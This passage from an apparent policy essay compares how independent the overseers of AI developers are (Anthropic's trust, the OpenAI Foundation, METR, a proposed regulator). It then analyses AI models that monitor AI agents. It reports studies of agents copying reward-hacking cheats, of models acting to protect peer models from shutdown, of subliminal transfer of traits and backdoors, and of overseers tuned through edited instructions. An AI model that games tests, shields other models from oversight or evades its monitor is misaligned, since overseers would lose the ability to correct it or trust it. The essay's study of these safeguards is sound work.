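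The trust fills its own vacancies, like the widow's committee in the IRS's letter, so the first members' preferences can persist long after they have gone. Because terms last only one year, a trustee who annoys the other trustees could also lose their seat within months, while annoying the company carries no such risk as long as the other trustees are content.

Coles and colleagues classed a company director as co-opted if the director joined the board after the chief executive took office. By that measure, every Anthropic trustee is co-opted, because Amodei was chief executive before the trust existed, and so is every director the trustees have elected. This would seriously undermine their independence if Amodei had chosen them, but it matters much less if the trustees make up their own minds. Evidence from ordinary boards can't settle which is true of Anthropic.

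### An empty seat

The trust has a board majority only if the trustees fill all four of their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the company went public, reports that Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive had the casting vote in a tie, unless he had a conflict of interest.

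The trust could have filled the seat at any time during those months, and there is no evidence that the board split along these lines. But if it had, the chief executive would have won the vote. A drafter could prevent such a long vacancy by setting a deadline, like the 60-day limit on vacancies in the mother's trust.

### Pay and information

The trustees own no stake in Anthropic. This matters a good deal because even a small holding could be worth a fortune. By Zinner's account, the company's share sales in November raised about $117 billion after expenses. The rule on shares doesn't cover trustees' fees, however. The trust's only asset is a share that earns nothing, so any fees must come from elsewhere. If they come from Anthropic, the safest arrangement would be an amount that the company can't raise for a helpful trustee or cut for a difficult one.

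The trustees depend largely on the company they oversee for information. According to loops, Anthropic must notify them before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or a sale of most of its shares. That gives them time to act through their directors. They would not learn from such a notice that a safety test had been badly run.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Three of the four trustees come from public health, foreign policy and economics, and the fourth is an astrophysicist who advises the government on national security. People with these backgrounds may be hard to pressure but may still not know what to ask about a model's training.

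### Can somebody overrule the trust?

The most serious objection to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been that its powers may not be secure. Anthropic said from the start that the trust was an experiment. When it announced the details in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) also describes this provision. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that if investors could overrule the trustees, Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything investors disliked.

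The company replied that a new institution needs a way to correct its mistakes, and that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. This is reasonable, and a settlor who has never seen her protector at work might also want a power to override him in an emergency. But no one can judge such a power without knowing its scope, and the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. A separate voting agreement, which loops thought might bind the trustees in their choice of directors, was also unpublished. loops found nothing in the company's charter at that time that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

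Going public changed who might overrule the trust. In 2023 large investors such as Amazon and Google seemed the most likely to do so. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The founders now hold a majority of the votes on those matters. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as meaning that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders get a special class of share for this kind of purpose, which carries votes only on certain limited matters.

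If he is right, the executives and their employees can together overrule the body that oversees the executives. Section 672(c) would treat most of those employees as related or subordinate to an executive, and would presume them subservient. That presumption may be unfair to Anthropic's staff, many of whom could easily find other jobs and some of whom joined because they worry about AI. Even so, someone designing a check on a chief executive from scratch would be unlikely to let him remove it with his employees' consent.

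Supporters of the trust answer that influence over the trustees differs from formal control, and that the trustees' power to elect a majority of the board is real. They are right that this power is unusual, since few founders give outsiders the legal power to elect a board that could dismiss them. The founders' share also lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust may therefore become more independent as it gets older, the opposite of what Coles and colleagues found on ordinary boards. But the most important decisions may have to be made before that happens.

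### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a charity and later added a business. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On paper this power is stronger than the Anthropic trust's, because it covers the whole board.

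Almost every director of the foundation was also a director of the company, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. A foundation director who thought the company's board had failed would have been voting to dismiss themselves and most of their fellow directors. In the mother's trust, this would be like giving the removal power to the bank.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could have challenged the change in court. They agreed not to in return for commitments, several of which concern this overlap. According to the Delaware attorney general's statement of October 2025:

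- Within a year, the foundation was to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.
- One of them would be the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter, who could attend the company's board meetings as an observer.
- The committee could stop the release of a model.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors had to consider only its mission, and not the shareholders' profits.
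- The attorney general would get advance notice of significant changes to the company's governance.

Two separate directors are far too few to outvote the rest, but they give the foundation someone who can review the company's decisions without having made them. Kolter's committee can also stop a release without the full board. I think the attorneys general matter more than either director because OpenAI can't appoint or dismiss them. But they have many other duties and are unlikely to notice a slow decline in the quality of supervision.

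OpenAI also used a narrow definition of independence in 2023, when it counted directors as independent if they held no equity in the company. This definition did not disqualify friends, former colleagues, or owners of other companies that did business with OpenAI. Section 672(c) is crude, but it lists at least five categories of related or subordinate parties.

The OpenAI foundation's history shows that a legal power of removal can have little practical effect. On November 17, 2023, when the charity's board had full control, it dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Hilton Goodwyn, by contrast, ran his trusts for years with no right to dismiss anybody. A board elected by Anthropic's trustees might face the same difficulty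 as OpenAI's board, since it too would need the staff to keep working.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator can only investigate and publish its findings. It can't dismiss anyone or stop a release, so most of its value depends on what it is allowed to see and whether it is free to publish harsh criticism.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed it drafts with and without redactions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) considered Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR, which had seen non-public material, wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

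Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR published an updated review alongside the original, explained the differences in an appendix, and promised another review if Anthropic's public version differed from what METR expected. Publishing both versions is good practice because readers can see what the evaluator thought before the company responded, which makes it harder for a company to privately persuade an evaluator to change its view.

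METR was critical again in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but it thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November it estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it judged that an earlier company report had understated the acceleration.

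These reviews are the sort of evidence that was missing in *Wyly*, where the trustees never turned down a recommendation. METR publicly disagreed with the company on things the company cared about, and the company gave it access again. An evaluator afraid of losing access would probably have softened its criticism in May.

### What the public doesn't get to see

Redactions are harder to assess. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but without this evidence readers have to take METR's word for the estimate. They can rely on it only to the extent that METR is independent.

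The public version of the October review left out some examples that had led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic, which chose the omissions, may not have meant to make the report look better, since a detailed account of how a monitor fails would help anyone trying to evade it. But a company that decides what to redact will often have a respectable reason to remove facts that embarrass it.

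Evaluators can partly remedy this by stating publicly whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers who trust METR then know how much the redactions matter without seeing the confidential information.

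Money seems to be less of a problem here than in Gujarat. METR's stated policy, at least up to 2025, was to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they had given it free use of their models. But METR still needs the companies to give it access. Without breaking a contract or giving a reason, a company can decline to invite METR next time, or invite a less demanding evaluator instead. In that respect an evaluator is worse off than the mother's bank, which gets a letter of dismissal that other people can see.

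The European Union has gone some way towards making outside evaluation an obligation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators must know the subject, be able to test models, and keep information secure.

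That helps with competence and makes it harder to shut out every evaluator. But the company still chooses them, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Duflo and colleagues' results suggest having a central body assign evaluators and a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating tests should be easier for AI than for trusts, because evaluators can run the same test on a model twice.

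### A regulator in the Commerce Department

A company can't choose its regulator or refuse its oversight. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none had become law. The news site Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

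The three proposals differ mainly in how much the regulator could demand beforehand. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It comes closest to giving the overseer its own source of information, since the evaluators would stay even if the company disliked their last report.

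The weak point is who can dismiss the regulator's head. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar presidents from removing the heads of certain agencies without good cause, and Congress had that power for most of a century. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" as grounds for removal. In 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without alleging any of these. She sued, and a district court ordered the government to reinstate her. The appeals court refused to suspend the order, but the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts.

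On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts held that Congress can't protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from removal without cause, according to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, vastly expands presidential removal authority* (2026) takes this as a sign that the central bank has a special constitutional status.

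An AI regulator with power to block a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could remove its head at will, whatever Congress wrote in the statute. Putting the agency in the Commerce Department supports the same conclusion, because the president can already remove the secretary of commerce at will.

### The case for dismissal at will

The argument for the ruling is that it makes regulators accountable to voters. According to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*, the Court reasoned that officials who use executive power must answer to the president. The president answers to the voters. If a regulator who is protected from removal approves a dangerous model, or blocks a safe one that would have helped millions of people, the voters have nobody to punish. Smith (2026), in *Trump v. Slaughter*, welcomes the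 decision and stresses that it gives the same power to presidents of any party.

This argument is stronger for regulators than for trustees, because a president who dismisses an AI regulator usually isn't the one being regulated. Protection from dismissal also has drawbacks. Sitkoff's complaint about entrenched trustees applies equally to an agency head who has grown too friendly with the industry and has five years left to serve.

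The case against letting the president dismiss the regulator is that AI companies can influence the president. A developer can't dismiss the regulator itself, but it can give money to campaigns, promise to build data centres in politically important states, and complain that a stubborn official is helping China. The mother worked through Ruth in much the same way. The president may also have interests of their own. The government buys and uses AI systems, and a president may want a model released, or a critic's company investigated, for reasons that have little to do with safety.

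Before the ruling, Slaughter told NPR that preserving the FTC's independence was vital (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The FTC's statute had also reserved some seats for the minority party. A commissioner from that party can read the same files as the majority and publish a dissent, which is useful even if she loses every vote, but a president who can dismiss her for dissenting can make the reserved seats worthless.

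The accountability argument seems strong for broad policy, such as how much risk the country should accept in return for faster progress. It is much weaker for findings of fact, such as whether a particular model can help someone make a pathogen. Voters don't need a president's opinion on that question, and an official who can be dismissed for an unwelcome answer is not a reliable source.

Congress could separate testing from the power to block models. A body that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to fall outside the ruling. Roberts accepted that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", but Michigan Public notes that his examples were the courts and the Federal Reserve, so the exception might not cover a testing body. Congress could also require the regulator to publish its evaluations before making a decision, so that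 a decision that contradicted them would be easy to spot. Because the ruling concerns federal officers, a state could still protect its own AI regulator from removal by the governor, and none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

The table sets the four arrangements against the six conditions. For the regulator it assumes that Congress passes something like the present proposals.

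| Condition | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI Foundation | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Proposed federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else appoints the overseer | No for the first trustees; mostly yes now, though trustees consult the company | Weak: the board picks its own members, and most sat on both boards in 2025 | No: Anthropic invites METR | Yes |
| The supervised can't dismiss it | Partly: founders and employees together may be able to overrule the trust | Partly: most directors would be judging themselves | No: Anthropic can stop inviting METR | Yes for companies, but the president needs no cause |
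| Pay doesn't depend on the answer | No stake in the company; fees are a separate matter | Independent directors held no equity under the 2023 definition | Yes: no fee, though METR needs access | Yes, if salaries come from public funds |
| Own sources of information | Weak: advance notice of certain steps | Some: the safety committee's chair attends company board meetings | Good, but only by consent | Potentially strong, especially with evaluators inside companies |
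| No close personal ties | The rule covers financial stakes only | Weak: the chief executive sat on both boards | Depends on the individuals | Depends on ethics rules and on who takes the job |
| Someone else chooses the successor | Yes: the other trustees, after notice to the board | Weak: the same overlapping board | No: Anthropic can pick another evaluator | Yes: the president, normally with the Senate's consent |

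## When the overseer is itself an AI system

An organisation can also give the overseer's job to an AI model. Suppose a charitable foundation lets an AI agent, a model that can act as well as answer questions, manage its $50 million. The agent trades investments, pays grants and settles invoices. A second model, the overseer, reads every transaction and has the power to suspend and replace the agent. The foundation's director chose both models.

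The overseer can remove the agent, much as Ruth can remove the mother's bank. The foundation should at least stop the overseer from installing a copy of itself as the agent, because it would then be checking its own work. Any further requirements depend on what the foundation fears might go wrong.

### Three meanings of independence

People who call an AI overseer "independent" may mean any of three things:

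- It is independent of whoever installed it. If the director wants to hire his brother's building firm at twice the market price, the overseer stops the payment even though the director chose it.
- It is independent of the agent it watches. If the agent hides a trading loss, the overseer reports the loss and doesn't cover for the agent.
- It is independent in its errors. A forged invoice that fools the agent doesn't also fool the overseer.

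An overseer can have one kind of independence without the others. A model from a rival developer may have no connection with the agent and still approve the brother's contract because the director wrote its instructions. Two models that have never communicated may accept the same forged invoice because their developers trained them on much the same text. Section 672(c) covers only ties to the settlor, so a list for AI overseers would have to cover more.

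### A status test for the overseer

Such a list might disqualify a model if it has the same developer as the agent, if both were adapted from the same general-purpose base model, or if the foundation pays the model's developer.

| Question | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer as the agent? | A company whose model has to find fault with its own product | Models from different developers that make the same mistakes |
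| Same base model? | The closest resemblances, and habits that pass from one model to another in training | Family ties that developers haven't disclosed |
| Does the foundation pay the developer? | A small developer that can't afford to lose the foundation's business | A director who edits a free model himself |

The question about payment also excludes too many models. Almost every commercial model would fail it, even though a $20,000 fee is insignificant to a company with millions of customers. The director could pass the test by downloading a free model, but he would then run it on the foundation's own computers, where he could change it as he likes.

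Answers to the questions about origin depend on what developers disclose. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to exam questions. When a Google model and one from the company Writer both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models, so the pair would have passed a status test. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues more generally that vendor labels are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping text, adapt common base models and test against the same benchmarks.

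### Who can edit the overseer

If the mother wants Ruth to approve something, she has to persuade her, pay her or replace her. She can't rewrite Ruth's convictions overnight. The director can do something very like that to a model:

1. He can change its instructions, for instance by adding a line saying that contracts with his relatives have already passed review.
2. He can change what it sees, by leaving his brother's name out of the file.
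3. He can retrain it, or have the developer do so, on examples where such payments are acceptable.
4. He can switch to another version that has the same name.

None of this depends on the fear of dismissal that Judge Rice expected to sway Corning's trustee. The director can also test overseers before choosing one in a way that no settlor can. He could try fifty sets of instructions on his brother's contract in an afternoon and keep the set that leads the AI to approve it. The mother can't ask fifty possible protectors about the payment she has in mind and count on all of them to forget it.

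The developer has similar powers. An update that makes the overseer less fussy could change its judgment at thousands of organisations at once, and the foundation might not notice. If the developer retires the old version, the foundation has to accept a new overseer that it may not have tested.

A rule that the director can't dismiss the overseer therefore gives little protection if he still controls its instructions. But a model is easier to check than Ruth, because the foundation can freeze a particular version, log every change to its instructions, and rerun last year's decision to see whether the answer changes.

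### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose fraudsters send the foundation 1,000 forged invoices. The agent ought to reject them all but misses 10 percent, and the overseer, looking at the same invoices, would also miss 10 percent. Write *p* for the share that each misses, and *r* for the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, knowing that one model missed an invoice tells you nothing about the other. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same ones. The share that both miss is:

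*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

The *p*² is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The other term is the extra overlap, which equals *r* times *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of an event that happens with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.10 and *r* = 0, both models miss the same 1 percent of forged invoices, so ten out of 1,000 get through. With *r* = 0.6, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 percent, and 64 get through.

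The overseer catches 90 of the agent's 100 mistakes when *r* is 0, but only 36 when *r* is 0.6. Better models wouldn't solve this. The share of the agent's mistakes that the overseer catches is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), so while *r* stays at 0.6, that share can't exceed 40 percent, however small *p* becomes.

The value of *r* has to be measured, and for the best models it seems to be high. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave models pairs of answers and asked which was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one set of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

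In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between models, *r*, was 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* models are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2. Their majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8 percent of the time. A majority of independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

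The table applies these correlations to the forged invoices. It keeps each model's miss rate at 10 percent, which flatters the smaller models.

| Agent and overseer | Correlation | Forged invoices that get through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 10 |
| A leading model and a smaller, freely downloadable one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 16 |
| Average pair among nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45 |
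| Average pair among GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 60 |

Judging answers differs from spotting fraud, so the foundation's own figure could be higher or lower. Forecasting is closer to investment, and in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. These figures compare the size of errors, so they shouldn't be used in the formula for misses, but they suggest that an agent and an overseer could easily overrate the same investment.

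### Does a different developer make different mistakes?

The best-known evidence that similarity weakens AI oversight is *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). They had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. They also measured how much more each judge's own mistakes resembled those of the model it was judging than chance would produce, given the two models' accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was deserved, since accurate models resemble each other, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

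Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had made them. Kim and colleagues found the same with over 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. This 60 percent can't serve as *r* because it excludes questions that at least one of the models got right. Sharing a developer or a basic design made models more likely to agree on wrong answers, but accurate models agreed more often even when they shared neither.

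Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations come from multiple-choice tests. Newer studies mostly confirm that models' errors overlap, but give less reason to think that changing developer will fix this. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 among leading models from different companies, and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli found that pairs from the same family were only slightly more alike than other pairs, and that the three most similar pairs each included models from different companies.

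The evidence is more encouraging for checking another model's work, which is closer to what the foundation's overseer does. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. A checker improved results most when it came from a different family than the model it checked. Models that were good at solving the problems were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own or came from their family. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found that programs written by one model failed together more than programs written by different models did, although mixing models still brought less than half the gain that independence would have.

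However, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found no benefit from using an auditor from a different model family. In their system, two models proposed quotations for and against each of 300 claims, and a third, the auditor, decided what each quotation established. The verdicts were right about 77 to 81 percent of the time whichever auditor they used, and they were no more independent when the auditor came from another family.

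The task probably matters, because a wrong sum may convince only a model that reasons in the same way, while a misleading quotation can mislead anyone. Using a model from a different developer is a sensible default for the foundation, but it doesn't replace measuring *r* on the foundation's own kind of transactions.

### Favouring familiar work

An overseer might see a fault and still judge it too leniently because the work resembles its own. This bias is hard to measure, since a good model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better.

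Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how much differences in answer quality can distort estimates of a judge's bias towards its own model family. Judges from four families made 9,312 comparisons of answers from all four, and no judge saw its own answers. The obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than the others, gave the Qwen judge a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge none. But Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

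That is a modest bias, but in close cases it could decide whether the overseer suspends the agent. Hiding the agent's name wouldn't help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and favoured answers from other models in its family about as much. The bias fell slightly when the judges could see who had written each answer.

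Where an action appears in a conversation can affect a model's rating of it more than being told who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changing code or forwarding an email. Models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own work than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect. In one test on code, the chance that a working change got a higher rating than a broken one fell from 99 percent to 89 percent when the model rated its change in the same response that produced it.

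So the foundation should at least run the overseer in a separate conversation, even if it can't afford a different model. The overseer might still protect the model it oversees. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to.

### When the agent changes the overseer

An overseer can also start out independent of the agent and lose that independence in training. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the design:

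1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a second model, the student, on the lists that remain.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it may answer that it loves cats.

Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Later experiments found that it can also happen between different models, but the effect is weaker and less frequent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose history they could compare exactly. When the teacher and student were the same model, the student's preference for the chosen animal typically rose by 35 percentage points in the runs that showed an effect. When the models had different designs,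 it rose by 2.5 points, and far fewer runs showed an effect.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, another copy of Qwen named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo.

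*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences that wouldn't harm the foundation, such as a love of cats, to abilities and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A student model trained on a teacher model's answers to unrelated requests became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters, while a student from another model family didn't improve.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments it vanished when they adjusted all of the student's internal settings instead of training a small add-on, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues produced the effect while adjusting all the settings, though in a much smaller model. A developer is unlikely to spoil an overseer this way by accident if the overseer and the agent are built on different base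 models. If they share one, the foundation should forbid anyone to train the overseer on the agent's output, however harmless that output looks.

Models can also pick up bad habits from what they read, without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to trick it could pass. Their instructions forbade such code. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed.

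Cheating still spread between agents when Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats. After seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as having failed, 59 of 172 agents cheated too. Cheating varied greatly between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat himself in most of the experiments.

The experiments tested workers, not overseers, but they are relevant to what happens after the overseer suspends an agent. In one, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the old one's written notes, the rate was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents that hadn't seen a cheat on their first problem. A replacement that reads the full record may copy what it finds, so the foundation should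 give it the account balances and contracts it needs and leave out the old agent's approved payments where possible. If the new agent must see those payments, a plain warning helps. In a team where 54 of 84 agents would otherwise have cheated, a message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number to 18.

### Remedies and what they cost

Using a different developer for the overseer reduces favouritism and makes the overseer less likely to pick up the agent's traits. The foundation has to pay for a second contract and show its accounts to another company. If one developer is well ahead of the rest, the foundation also has to accept a weaker overseer.

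To keep the director from controlling the overseer through updates, somebody outside his authority, such as an audit firm that he can't dismiss, would hold the overseer's instructions and approve each new version. The director could propose changes but not make them. Updates would be slower, and an overseer that hasn't been updated may not recognise a new type of fraud. The developer must also agree to keep the old version running.

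Giving people the power to replace the overseer ends the chain of models checking models. The overseer could suspend the agent within seconds, and a committee would decide whether to restore it or accept the overseer's choice of a replacement. Only the committee could replace the overseer. Its members would have to meet the same independence conditions as any human overseer, which would rule out the director's friends. People are slow, and a suspended agent can't sell a falling investment while it waits for their decision. But people make different mistakes from models. Kohli estimated that a panel of human judges was roughly twice as independent as the panel of models.

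The committee can plant test cases to check whether these measures are working. It could slip 200 forged invoices into the payments, arranged so that no money leaves the foundation. If the agent and the overseer each miss 20, they should share about two misses if their errors are independent and about thirteen if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. In Kohli's data, the estimate of independence stabilized after around 200 questions. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes judges share.

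Whoever controls the overseer's instructions must not see the planted test cases, or they could tune the overseer to catch only those. The cases can also make the overseer look more reliable than it is. Khullar and colleagues found that models often judged fixed examples written by others reliably and became lenient only when judging what they had just produced themselves. If the overseer and the agent are the same model, some tests should use transactions the agent actually proposed.

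### A weaker overseer with fewer ties

Each of these remedies may leave the foundation with a less capable overseer, and a weak model may miss frauds that a stronger relative of the agent would have caught. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player in chess would be expected to score about 91 percent, oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and only 9.4 percent in a war game. The success rate fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

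Whether the foundation should prefer the stronger overseer depends on the kind of violation. With forged invoices, a strong overseer might miss 10 percent and have errors that correlate at 0.6 with the agent's, while a weak one might miss 30 percent and have errors that don't correlate with the agent's. Of 1,000 forged invoices, 64 would get past both the agent and the strong overseer, but only 30 would get past both the agent and the weak one. The weak overseer is better here because its mistakes are independent of the agent's.

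If the agent is stealing, its own check is worthless and only the overseer's miss rate matters. Of 1,000 thefts, the strong overseer misses 100 and the weak one misses 300. The strong overseer is therefore the better choice unless its resemblance to the agent raises its misses to 300 or more.

A foundation that can afford both overseers could let either one suspend the agent. If they miss thefts independently, only 30 of the 1,000 thefts escape both. But using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 2 percent of honest transactions, and they object to mostly different ones, the committee has to review nearly 4 percent of honest transactions.

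Letting the models vote would be less reliable. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six leading ones, the majority's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 percent without the other models. On a second set, about which of two answers was safer, the mixed group scored 71.3 percent and those three scored 68.0.
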